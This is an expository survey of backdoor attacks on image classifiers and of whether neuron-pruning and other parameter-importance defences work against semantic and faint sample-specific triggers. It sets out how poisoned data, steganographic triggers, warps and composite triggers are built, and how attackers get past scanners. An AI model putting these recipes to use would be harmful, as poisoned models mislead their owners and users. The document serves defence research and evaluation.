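# Semantic and invisible sample-specific backdoors, and whether parameter-importance defences work on them

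## Backdoors, triggers and the three jobs of a defence

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or feature that an attacker has chosen in advance. On every other input, the model behaves as its owner expects. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor might classify photographs correctly for months, yet label any photograph that has a small mark in the corner as "bird". Some papers call a backdoor a trojan.

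A neural network is made of many small units, called neurons, connected by numerical weights that are set during training. If a backdoor depends on only a few neurons or weights, a defender could score each one by how much it affects the model's behaviour, then delete or adjust the ones that look suspicious. Defences that work this way are called parameter-importance defences. Researchers developed most of them on one easy case, a fixed patch of pixels stamped on mislabelled training images. Attackers can also use harder triggers, either a natural feature of the scene, such as the colour of a car, or a faint pattern that differs from one image to the next. A defence that works against the patch may not work against these.

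### A patch on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including birds, frogs and automobiles. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify images with a certain mark as "bird". The attacker takes 75 training images of other things, overwrites a 3×3 block of pixels in one corner of each with the same black-and-white pattern, changes their labels to "bird" and puts them back. The victim then trains an ordinary network on all 50,000 images in the usual way.

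Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced this recipe in *BadNets*, and the attack now goes by that name. When Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced it on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, about 75 images were enough. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels, but the labels on these images don't match their visible content. They all have the corner pattern, which the rest of the training set lacks, so the network fits them by learning that the pattern means "bird".

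Gu and colleagues first worked with handwritten digits, where a single bright pixel could serve as the trigger. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without a backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits were not given the attacker's label. A user who tests such a model only on clean images will find nothing wrong. On US traffic signs, with a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger, the network classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. It also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

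The same paper contains the observation behind most parameter-importance defences. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons late in the traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. They then multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20 and retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded the model might. Accuracy on triggered signs was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication, so the neurons did carry the backdoor. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, which suggests that these neurons also played some part in classifying clean signs.

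### Poisoning rate, attack success rate and benign accuracy

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. In the example, it is 75 out of 50,000, or 0.15%. Not all authors calculate it this way. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) divide the number of poisoned images by the number of clean ones, which turns a 10% rate into 11.1%. Turner and colleagues often give the share of a single class, so their 6% is 0.6% of the whole training set.

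Benign accuracy (BA) is the model's accuracy on ordinary test images. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where x is a test image, y its true class, T the operation that adds the trigger, f the model and t the target class. The condition after the bar leaves out images that belong to the target class already, since a bird labelled "bird" is no evidence of a backdoor.

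Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 test images are birds. The tester sets those aside and stamps the pattern on the other 9,000. If the model labels 8,820 of them "bird", the ASR is 8,820 / 9,000, or 98%. If it labels 9,200 of the 10,000 unstamped images correctly, the BA is 92%. Suppose a defender then deletes some neurons and repeats both tests. If the model now labels 270 stamped images "bird" and 9,050 unstamped images correctly, the ASR falls to 3% and the BA to 90.5%.

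Some papers include the target class when calculating ASR. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives a formula that averages over the whole test set. Before the defence, this would barely change the result. Afterwards, if the repaired model still recognises 950 of the 1,000 real birds when they carry the pattern, the count becomes 1,220 out of 10,000, which gives an ASR of 12.2% instead of 3%. With ten equal classes, even a perfect repair would leave a reported ASR of about 10%. Residual figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers count the same way.

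A low ASR also does not mean that the model classifies triggered images correctly. The 8,730 stamped images that are not classified as "bird" after the defence might still be misclassified, for example as frogs when they are trucks. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which runs many attacks against many defences under common settings, therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that receive their correct label.

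### Labels are one thing, triggers another

In the running example, a frog carries the label "bird". This is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker takes triggered training images from other classes and relabels them. Its weakness is that a person looking at the image can see that the label is wrong. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. They found about 20 of the poisoned images by inspecting the worst 300 or so.

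Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct, so the attacker may mark only pictures that really are birds. When Turner and colleagues simply stamped a quarter of the images in the target class, the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. A network that can recognise a bird by its shape can classify the images without relying much on the pattern. When they first perturbed the images slightly to make the birds harder to recognise, 75 such images gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes. Clean-label attacks are still the weaker kind, needing a higher poisoning rate and reaching a lower ASR, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024).

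None of this depends on what the trigger looks like. The trigger need not even be a patch. The blended attack, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a whole second picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, faintly into each image:

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x,

where k is the trigger picture and α the blend ratio. With α at 0.1, a pixel of brightness 100 that lies under a trigger pixel of brightness 200 becomes 110. The attacker can keep α low in the training images, where someone might look, and raise it later when using the backdoor, because the ASR climbs with α. In a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 images, 115 blended images could be enough for an ASR above 80%.

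The blended trigger is hard to see, but it is the same cartoon in every image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines an attack as sample-specific if any two different images receive different triggers. The paper's attack, usually abbreviated SSBA or ISSBA, hides a short string in each image as faint noise. A semantic trigger is a meaningful feature that the photograph already contains, so it requires no edit.

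An attack's trigger and its labelling strategy can vary independently. According to the classification in *BackdoorBench*, BadNets and the attack of Turner and colleagues both use a fixed trigger, but only BadNets changes labels. SSBA and Sleeper Agent are both sample-specific, but only SSBA changes labels. The standard attacks with harder triggers are dirty-label, like BadNets. Li, Li and colleagues relabel every poisoned image to the target class, at a poisoning rate of 10%. The best-known semantic triggers come from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), which uses green cars (30 images in the CIFAR data), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of vertically striped walls (12). In their survey, *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) write that the attacker gives a chosen label to all images with the feature. Comparing these attacks with BadNets therefore changes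 the trigger but not the labelling strategy. Failure on a clean-label patch shows a different weakness in a defence from failure on these harder triggers.

### Two kinds of attacker

The attacker in the running example tampers only with the data. The victim chooses the network and runs the training, which produces the backdoor. Chen and colleagues assumed an even weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set and can add only a few examples.

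Other attackers control training. They may run a cloud service that trains models for customers, or publish a finished model for download. They can poison the data, and they can also change the training objective or set weights by hand. Gu and colleagues assumed this stronger attacker, and they adjusted the training settings in some of their digit experiments. But their BadNets attack needs only poisoned data, so later work classes it as a data-poisoning attack.

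The distinction matters because some well-known attacks with varying triggers require the attacker to control training. Dunnett and colleagues class BadNets, the blended attack and SSBA as data poisoning. They class two others as outsourced-training attacks: the input-aware attack, which generates a separate patch for each image, and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. According to Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, an attacker who controls training can add a penalty that pulls the network's internal response to triggered images towards its response to clean ones. If a defence works on BadNets but fails on an attack of that sort, the cause may be the trigger or the attacker's control of training. Comparing BadNets with SSBA better isolates the effect of the trigger, because the victim trains the model in both cases.

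### Detecting a model, detecting an input, removing a backdoor

Xu and colleagues distinguish three jobs that a backdoor defence can do. Model detection decides whether a network has a backdoor. Input detection decides whether an image carries a trigger. Removal, which many papers call mitigation, produces a network in which the trigger no longer works. The first two are yes-or-no decisions, so their measures are the hit rate (the share of backdoored models or triggered images that the defence flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean ones that it flags). Removal is measured by comparing ASR and BA before and after the defence is applied.

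Most parameter-importance defences only do removal. Xu and colleagues tabulate 17 defences by job, and list the four pruning methods among them (Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP and RNP, each of which uses its own score to choose which neurons to delete) under removal alone. These methods assume that the network may have a backdoor and do not test whether it does. Fine-Pruning deletes neurons that stay dormant on clean images, but a network without a backdoor can also have dormant neurons, so the deletions are not evidence of an attack.

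A removal method can still find a backdoor in the sense that it selects the neurons that carry it. Wu and colleagues call this backdoor identification and list it separately from backdoor detection. A researcher who has the true trigger can check the selection directly by measuring how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger is added to an input. A real defender doesn't have the trigger. The fall in ASR is indirect evidence that the method selected the right neurons. This evidence is good when the method only deletes a few neurons, but much weaker when further training follows the deletion, as in Fine-Pruning, because the retraining may have caused the fall.

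### What would count as transfer

A defence transfers if it works as well on a new kind of trigger as on fixed patches, without retuning. For removal, that means a similar fall in ASR and a similar loss of BA, with the same network, data, poisoning rate and defence settings. Suppose again that a method lowers the patch's ASR from 98% to 3% and BA from 92% to 90.5%. It has transferred if it lowers a sample-specific trigger's ASR from 98% to 6% and BA to 90%. It has not transferred if the ASR falls only to 70%, or if the ASR reaches 3% but BA drops to 75%, since deleting enough neurons will destroy any backdoor along with the rest of the model.

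A single combined score can hide that last case. Wu and colleagues report a defence effectiveness rate,

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in BA + 1) / 2,

with negative falls counted as zero. The patch result above scores 0.97. The ruined model with a BA of 75% still scores 0.89, and a defence that does nothing at all scores 0.5. The two falls are worth reading separately.

A detector transfers to a new trigger if it has a similar hit rate at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 patch-backdoored models and 5 of 100 clean ones. If it can flag 90 of 100 models with the new trigger only by also flagging 30 of the clean ones, it has not transferred.

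Comparisons between attacks need equal settings. Wu and colleagues found that the pruning settings of ANP and CLP strongly affect both ASR and BA, so retuning for each attack can produce a success that a defender who does not know the trigger could not repeat. The poisoning rate also matters, and not always in the expected direction. After CLP, the remaining ASR mostly rose with the poisoning rate, but after plain fine-tuning (further training on a small clean set), it first rose and then dropped sharply. Comparing a patch trigger at a 10% poisoning rate with a sample-specific trigger at 1% therefore reveals little about the triggers themselves. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, likewise describes many detectors as extremely sensitive to learning rate, number of training epochs and trigger characteristics.

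Even with equal settings, BadNets alone is a weak baseline. In *BackdoorBench*, most defences removed it easily, but most failed against the blended attack on all four datasets. Blended triggers are faint and cover the whole image, like the noise in SSBA, but they are the same in every image. If a defence fails against both the blended attack and SSBA, the cause is probably something other than variation between images. Testing only BadNets and SSBA is not enough to determine whether that variation is the cause.

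## How semantic backdoors are made

No two photographs of a green car have the same pixels, so a semantic trigger also varies from image to image. The photographs already contain the trigger, so the attacker only has to find suitable ones and give them a false label.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* shows the method in its simplest form, using green cars, racing stripes and striped walls as the backdoor features. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a server averages the results. The attacker, one of 100 participants, trained on a mixture of ordinary images and cars with the chosen feature relabelled "bird", then scaled up the update so that the backdoor would survive the averaging. After a single round, the shared model labelled almost all test images with that feature as birds, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. The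 backdoor then faded as the other participants continued training. The striped wall worked better than the green cars, perhaps because green cars are closer to the images that the other participants had.

These figures come from a narrow test. For each feature, the attacker trained on all but three of the available photographs, and the test set was 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of those three. An ASR near 100% therefore shows that the network recognises three scenes in slightly different views. A patch backdoor can be tested more broadly, because a tester can stamp the patch on 9,000 different images.

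### Triggers that are already in the scene

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, gave a definition that covers both kinds of trigger. Let X be the set of ordinary inputs and X\* the set of inputs that contain the trigger. A backdoored model θ\* does two tasks:

θ\*(x) = y for every x in X but outside X\*,

θ\*(x\*) = y\* for every x\* in X\*,

where y is the correct label and y\* the attacker's. With a pixel pattern, X\* and X do not overlap, because a stamped image is not something that a camera would produce. With a semantic trigger, some ordinary inputs already belong to X\*. The attacker may create extra examples for training but need not alter anything at inference, when the model is in use. A stranger's photograph of a green car will activate the backdoor.

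The correct label for a green car is "car", but the backdoor makes the model output "bird", so every success of the backdoor on an ordinary image is also an error on the main task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that X\* must be a small part of X. The 30 green cars in CIFAR-10 are 0.5% of its cars, or about 5 of the 1,000 cars in the test set, and misclassifying all of them would lower BA by only 0.05 percentage points. If a tenth of all cars were green, BA would fall by 1 percentage point.

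The definition also applies to text. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a backdoor that makes a model classify any film review containing a certain name as positive. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes triggers made of rare words from triggers based on meaning, such as any mention of a political figure.

Researchers disagree about whether an object the attacker brings, such as a pair of sunglasses, is a semantic trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put physical objects in a separate category because someone has to place them in the scene, while Abbasi and colleagues count glasses as semantic triggers. The distinction matters little to a defender who examines the network, since the trigger is a natural part of the picture either way.

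### Rare attributes and foreign groups

An attacker who uses a rare attribute needs enough photographs that show it and the ability to relabel them. It also helps if nobody else has such photographs. Correctly labelled green cars elsewhere in the training data teach the network the right answer, and in federated learning they make the shared model forget the backdoor faster. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) therefore removed all images with its striped-wall trigger from the participants' ordinary training data and from the test set. The paper also includes a closely related attack, the edge-case backdoor, which uses an unusual subgroup of a class as the trigger, in this case by labelling Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks.

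The attacker can go further and add images that belong to none of the classes. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, define a semantic backdoor in this way. The victim's training set D becomes

D′ = D ∪ B,

where the attacker draws the images in B from any distribution and labels all of them t, the target class. The best choice is a distribution that hardly overlaps with the original task, because overlap would cost accuracy on D.

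Their main example uses CIFAR-100, a companion to CIFAR-10 whose 100 classes form 20 superclasses, such as trees or household furniture. They add all the images from one superclass to one CIFAR-10 class. Putting the trees into "frog", for example, adds 2,500 training images to the 5,000 frogs, for a poisoning rate of 2,500 out of 52,500, or 4.8%. The network then labels both frogs and trees as "frog". The poisoned models were as accurate on ordinary images as clean ones, and their ASR was close to that accuracy. Clean models assigned the same superclass images to the target class at about the rate expected by chance.

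CIFAR-10 has no trees, so unlike the green cars, the trees in this variant don't conflict with anything in D, and the network doesn't have to make an exception to anything it has learned. Trees have no correct label among the ten classes, so robust accuracy is meaningless here, and successfully removing the backdoor can only spread the model's predictions for trees across the classes. The backdoor may also be broader than the attacker intended. Berta and colleagues found that many poisoned models tended to assign unfamiliar images in general to the target class, including images from groups the attacker had not used.

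Berta and colleagues assume that the attacker is the model's creator. Someone who only publishes poisoned data would have trouble getting images of trees into an unrelated dataset. They therefore designed their detector for an authority that checks a commercial training service.

### Two objects together

A trigger can be a combination of features that are each harmless on their own. In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a face-recognition network to identify two particular people correctly when each appears alone, but to report a third person when both are in the picture. The attack works with any photographs of the two. In another of their examples, a person holding an umbrella overhead makes an object detector report a traffic light.

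The attacker needs access to the training data, as well as images that contain both objects. For the umbrella, existing photographs were enough. For faces, Lin and colleagues cut a face out of one photograph and pasted it into another. For the small CIFAR-10 images, they joined half of one picture to half of another. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) also uses the version in which an aeroplane joined to a car is labelled "bird".

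At first, the network in the CIFAR-10 attack learned to associate "bird" with the seam between the two halves of each poisoned image, instead of the intended combination. A scanner that stimulates individual neurons recovered a straight line as the trigger. Lin and colleagues fixed this by adding joined pictures of two aeroplanes labelled "aeroplane", two frogs labelled "frog", and so on. The seam then appeared in every class and no longer predicted any of them, so the network had to learn the combination. The ASR was 80.8%, and BA fell from 82.7% to 82.4%. In the face-recognition task, which covered 1,283 people, poisoned images made up less than 0.1% of the training data and the ASR was 86.3%.

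Lin and colleagues argue that the attack creates no strong new link between a few neurons and the target class, because the network already has features for both objects. Their evidence is indirect, mainly the failure of two scanners built for patches. If they are right, a composite trigger challenges the premise of parameter-importance defences more directly than a green car does.

### Physical objects and generated features

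A physical trigger takes more work to prepare. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed 10 volunteers with and without seven kinds of object, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. This gave 535 clean photographs and 2,670 with a trigger. They then followed the BadNets method, relabelling photographs with one object as the target person. When such photographs made up a quarter of the training set, six of the seven objects gave an ASR of at least 98% in one standard network. Earrings reached only 69%, because face-recognition networks make little use of the edge of the face. The attack also needs a higher poisoning rate, which Wenger and colleagues put at 15–25%, compared with 0.15% for the corner patch on CIFAR-10.

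Attackers and researchers can make semantic backdoors without taking new photographs. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched public image collections for objects that often appear together. Relabelling every image of a table with a pencil on it as "chair" turns the pencil into a trigger without editing any images. A suitable trigger must appear often and with many different classes, as jeans do in photographs of guitars, motorcycles and skateboards. The classes themselves should rarely appear together, or the network may confuse them.

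Attackers can now use generative models to create the feature that serves as the trigger. In *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked networks that distinguish real faces from generated ones. They generated faces with rare attributes as triggers, such as an unusually broad smile on a very young face, and labelled them "real". They also generated the same faces without the trigger and labelled those "fake". When they left out this second set, the network tended to accept all of the attacker's faces as real, with or without the trigger. Poisoning less than 3% of the training data gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 99%.

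Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, used an image-editing model to add black sunglasses to real photographs. The backdoored network, which classifies hair colour, then gives the attacker's label to people wearing them. This attack again takes place in federated learning, where the attacker controls part of the training. To get past the server's rules for combining updates, the attacker estimates which weights matter most on clean data and limits changes to those, so that the backdoor settles in weights that matter less. This might make the backdoor easier to prune, because Fine-Pruning targets neurons that are hardly active on clean images.

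### The missing twin

The direct check on whether a defence selected the right neurons needs pairs of images. Every image with a corner patch has a clean twin, the same image before stamping. If a(x) is the output of a neuron on image x and T adds the trigger, the average of

a(T(x)) − a(x)

over many images shows how strongly the neuron responds to the trigger. Everything else in the picture cancels out. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is a measure of this kind.

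A photograph of a green car has no matching photograph of the same car at the same moment in red. How closely a researcher can approximate one depends on the variant of the backdoor.

| Variant | Closest comparison for a triggered image |
|---|---|
| Rare attribute, such as green cars | Photographs of other cars |
| Foreign group added to a class | None, since the whole image is the trigger |
| Two objects together | An image with only one of them, or two images of one class joined in the same way |
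| Physical object | Another photograph of the same person without it |
| Generated or edited feature | The same image without the feature |

When only a loose comparison exists, the researcher has to compare group averages. Suppose a neuron's average output is 4.0 on green cars and 1.5 on other cars. The difference might come from the colour, or from grass in the background if the green cars stand in fields more often. With only 12 photographs of cars in front of striped walls, such coincidences are likely. Wenger and colleagues varied the setting and background, so even the volunteers' photographs with and without sunglasses differ in more than the sunglasses.

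Someone could make trigger-free copies of the green-car images afterwards by repainting the cars in an image editor. But editing leaves traces, and the seam in the composite attack shows that a network readily learns to detect them. A neuron that responds to these traces would then look like part of the backdoor. Editing can't produce useful copies for the trees among the frogs, because the tree is itself the trigger and removing it leaves an empty picture.

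This loss mainly affects researchers, since a real defender could not produce the pairs for a patch either. For many semantic backdoors, the direct check is unavailable or approximate, so researchers have to rely on the fall in attack success rate (ASR) instead.

### Backdoors without an attacker

A network can acquire much the same behaviour by accident. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and about 15% of its training images of hummingbirds clearly show a bird feeder. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected photographs of feeders with no hummingbird in them, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled these "hummingbird". The researchers found 322 such features in 233 classes, and they call the effect a spurious class extension because the class has grown to include images that do not belong to it. Berta and colleagues' attacker produces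 the same result on purpose by adding B to D.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) build a general argument from this resemblance. They pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to other images then made the network more likely to predict "cat". An ordinary training set could plausibly include cats in hats, so nothing in the data identifies the hats as an attack. An attacker doesn't always need to tamper with the data, either. A tennis ball pasted into a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. Parameter-importance defences assume that the parameters serving a backdoor behave differently from those serving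 ordinary features. This is plausible when the trigger is a patch that occurs nowhere else, but much less plausible when it is a hat.

Detection may still be possible, because the argument applies only to a defender who has no other information. Berta and colleagues' authority has the clean training set and can train clean models for comparison.

Accidental weaknesses are also common, although the largest count of them concerns a different kind of trigger. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 models downloaded from public sources, with no known poisoning. They found 315 fixed transformations that change a model's answer on most inputs but not a human's. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused about 94% of the validation images to be assigned to a single class. Existing scanners found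 at most 65 of these weaknesses. Tao and colleagues trace them mainly to the composition of the training data. But most of the triggers are patterns constructed by a search algorithm, and someone would have to add them to the input. The bird feeder is the closer parallel to a green car because it works without altering the input.

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, use the word "backdoor" even more broadly. They searched for image transformations that make a deployed filter for explicit images reveal the demographic group of a face, and they describe this as activating a backdoor that was already there.

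These biases make it harder to define a false alarm in model detection. A detector that flags any class with an unexpected natural trigger would flag ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which respond to such triggers even though nobody has attacked them. For removal, there is some encouraging evidence. Neuhaus and colleagues split each class's score into components, had a person mark the ones that responded to something irrelevant, and cancelled their positive contributions. The classifiers then relied less on the spurious features, with almost no loss of accuracy. The marking took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet and depended on a person recognising irrelevant features, such as a feeder in images of a bird.

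A clean model's biases also affect how to interpret an ASR. Suppose a clean network labels 40% of bird feeders "hummingbird", and an attacker raises this to 95% by poisoning. A defence that brings it back to 40% has removed everything the attacker added, even though a 40% ASR looks like a partial failure. The ASR of a semantic backdoor should therefore be compared with a clean model's rate on the same images. Berta and colleagues report that rate, and when choosing the foreign group for each poisoned model, they excluded the group that a clean model most often put in the target class.

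## How invisible sample-specific triggers are made

An attacker who uses sample-specific triggers edits each ordinary photograph differently. Every triggered image therefore has a clean original, which the green cars lacked, so researchers can directly measure how each neuron responds to the trigger. The best-known attack of this kind, SSBA, takes its method from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent things such as pictures.

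### Hiding a string in a photograph

In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) trained two neural networks to hide web links in photographs and recover them. The encoder takes a photograph and a string of bits, and produces a nearly identical photograph that contains the string. The decoder recovers the string from the altered photograph. The system could recover 56-bit links from video of printed or displayed pictures, despite changes in lighting and viewing angle.

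Li and colleagues turned this technique into a backdoor attack. The attacker chooses one short string, such as the name of the target class or a random character, and trains an encoder and a decoder together on clean images. The training penalises visible changes to the image and errors in the recovered string. The attacker then hides the same string in a tenth of the training images, changes their labels to the target class and passes the dataset to the victim.

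Suppose the target class is "goldfish" and one of the altered images shows a bullfrog. The victim's network can fit the false "goldfish" label by learning to recognise whatever the encoder added, as with the corner patch in BadNets. The victim never sees the string or the decoder, which was only needed to train the encoder. To use the backdoor, the attacker gives the encoder a new photograph and the same string.

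Training the encoder took about seven and a half hours on a subset of ImageNet, and altering an image took 0.2 seconds. An attacker can also reuse an encoder on a different dataset. One that Li and colleagues trained on faces worked almost as well on ImageNet as one trained on ImageNet.

Their formal definition of a sample-specific attack covers more than this one method. Let G(x) be the altered version of image x, and T(G(x)) the trigger that it contains. The attack is sample-specific if and only if

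T(G(xᵢ)) ≠ T(G(xⱼ)) for every pair of different images xᵢ and xⱼ.

The blended attack is not sample-specific under this definition, because its trigger is the same picture k every time. This classification depends on Li and colleagues counting only k as the trigger, because the change that blending makes to the pixels of image x, α(k − x), does differ from one image to the next. The definition sets no minimum difference between two triggers and leaves open whether a trigger made for one image would work on another.

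### Results without a defence

At a 10% poisoning rate, SSBA works about as well as a patch trigger. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.5%, compared with 99.7% for BadNets. BA was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% for a clean model. On photographs of 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M, a face-recognition dataset, the ASR was 100%, and BA was 96.5%, compared with 97.3% for a clean model. Poisoning 2% of the training data gave an ASR above 95% on both datasets.

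Other researchers have reproduced the attack at the 10% rate. In *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022) found an ASR of 99.98% on traffic signs and 99.88% on facial attribute recognition.

SSBA is much less reliable when the attacker can alter fewer images. In *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. The BadNets patch had an ASR of 100%, but SSBA had only 0.76%, so the network had not learned the backdoor. On a 20-person face dataset at the same poisoning rate, SSBA reached 87.5% with one type of network and 1% with another.

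Trigger strength may be part of the reason. In the CIFAR-10 test, SSBA changed no pixel by more than about 5% of the brightness range, while the largest changes in the ImageNet test were about 33%. The datasets and image sizes also differed, so the two tests can't isolate the cause. Anyone who tests a defence on SSBA should first confirm that the attack works without the defence, because otherwise the defence may seem to remove a backdoor that was never there.

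### How invisible the triggers are

A common measure of how closely an altered image matches the original is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where 255 is the highest brightness value and MSE is the average squared change in a pixel's value. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. The table gives the figures that Li and colleagues measured on ImageNet. The typical change is the square root of the MSE, calculated here from the PSNR.

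| Attack | PSNR | Typical change (of 255) | Largest change (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25.6 | 13 | 236 |
| SSBA | 27.2 | 11 | 83 |
| Blended | 45.8 | 1.3 | 23 |

By PSNR, SSBA is barely closer to the original image than a plainly visible patch. PSNR averages the change over the whole image, so it doesn't show how the change is distributed. The patch drastically changed less than 1% of the picture, while SSBA makes smaller changes everywhere, which the eye may overlook. On traffic signs, Zhong and colleagues measured an average change per pixel value of 5.0 for SSBA and 0.2 for a patch.

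The figure for the blended attack is high because Li and colleagues used an unusual trigger. They blended in the same small square that they used for BadNets, at 10% strength, so most of the image did not change. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) reports a PSNR of only 21.0 for a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, below the 25.8 for BadNets.

People's impressions of SSBA also differ. Li and colleagues write that their altered images look natural, but Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, describe an unnatural "black fog" in an SSBA example. They were promoting a competing attack, and their test of whether people could spot altered images did not include SSBA. Tancik and colleagues claimed only that their original method "approaches perceptual invisibility". "Faint" probably describes SSBA's triggers more accurately than "invisible".

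Compressing an image can severely weaken a backdoor attack by removing the fine detail that many faint triggers depend on, according to *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026).

### Attacks that control training

Two earlier attacks also vary the trigger, but both assume that the attacker trains the model. The first is the input-aware attack (IAD), which Nguyen and Tran (2020) introduced in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*. A generator network g takes an image x and produces a pattern for it, which the attacker pastes over part of the image. The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together on three kinds of example:

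- a clean image with its correct label
- an image with its own trigger and the target label
- an image with a trigger made for a different image, and its correct label

The last kind teaches the classifier to ignore borrowed triggers. Left to itself, the generator would settle on one pattern for every image, so Nguyen and Tran add a penalty:

L = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖.

This is large when two different images, x and x′, receive similar patterns. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.3%, and the classifier correctly labelled 88.2% of images carrying a trigger made for a different image. The patterns vary but are not faint, and Wang and colleagues criticise the attack for changing pixels by large amounts.

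WaNet, by Nguyen and Tran (2021), distorts the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. The attacker places a coarse grid over the image, gives each grid point a small random shift and interpolates smoothly between them. This produces a warping field, which specifies how far to shift each part of the image. The attacker uses the same field for every image, but its effect on the pixels depends on what the image shows. If a shift lands halfway between a pixel of brightness 100 and a neighbour of brightness 200, the new value is 150. In a clear sky where both pixels are 100, the same shift changes nothing.

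When Nguyen and Tran trained a network normally on warped images, it tended to learn small pixel artefacts of the process instead of the warp itself. They therefore added images with randomly altered warps and correct labels, so that the network had to recognise the attacker's chosen warp. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.6%, and accuracy on images with other warps was 93.6%. People trying to tell altered images from originals were wrong 28% of the time, compared with 7% for patches and the 50% expected from guessing.

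### Later attacks with faint triggers

BppAttack reduces the number of colours in an image. A standard image has 256 brightness levels for each of red, green and blue, and Wang and colleagues round these to 32. For example, a value of 100 becomes 99, and rounding moves no value by more than about 4. They then apply dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to hide the bands that rounding can leave. People judging whether these images had been altered were wrong 49% of the time.

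Such small changes are hard for a network to learn, so the attacker again has to control training. Wang and colleagues generated other small perturbations that push an image towards the target class, and trained the network not to treat those as the trigger. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.9%.

*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) is an attack on medical image analysis. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength (its amplitude) and a position (its phase). The attacker mixes the amplitudes of the broadest waves with those of a chosen trigger picture and leaves the phases unchanged. This keeps shapes in place, so the attack also works on networks that label every pixel of a scan. In one experiment, the attacker aimed to make the network label a tumour as healthy kidney.

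Gao and colleagues' SIBA uses a fixed trigger. It changes at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, each by no more than 8 brightness levels, and an optimisation procedure chooses the positions. At a 1% poisoning rate, the ASR was 97.6%. Like the blended attack, SIBA has a faint trigger that is not sample-specific, so it is also a useful comparison for SSBA. The comparison is imperfect because SSBA changes nearly all the pixels in an image.

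| Attack | What stays the same for every image | Does the attacker control training? |
|---|---|---|
| SSBA | The encoder and the hidden string | No |
| IAD | The trigger generator | Yes |
| WaNet | The warping field | Yes |
| BppAttack | The rounding and dithering rule | Yes |
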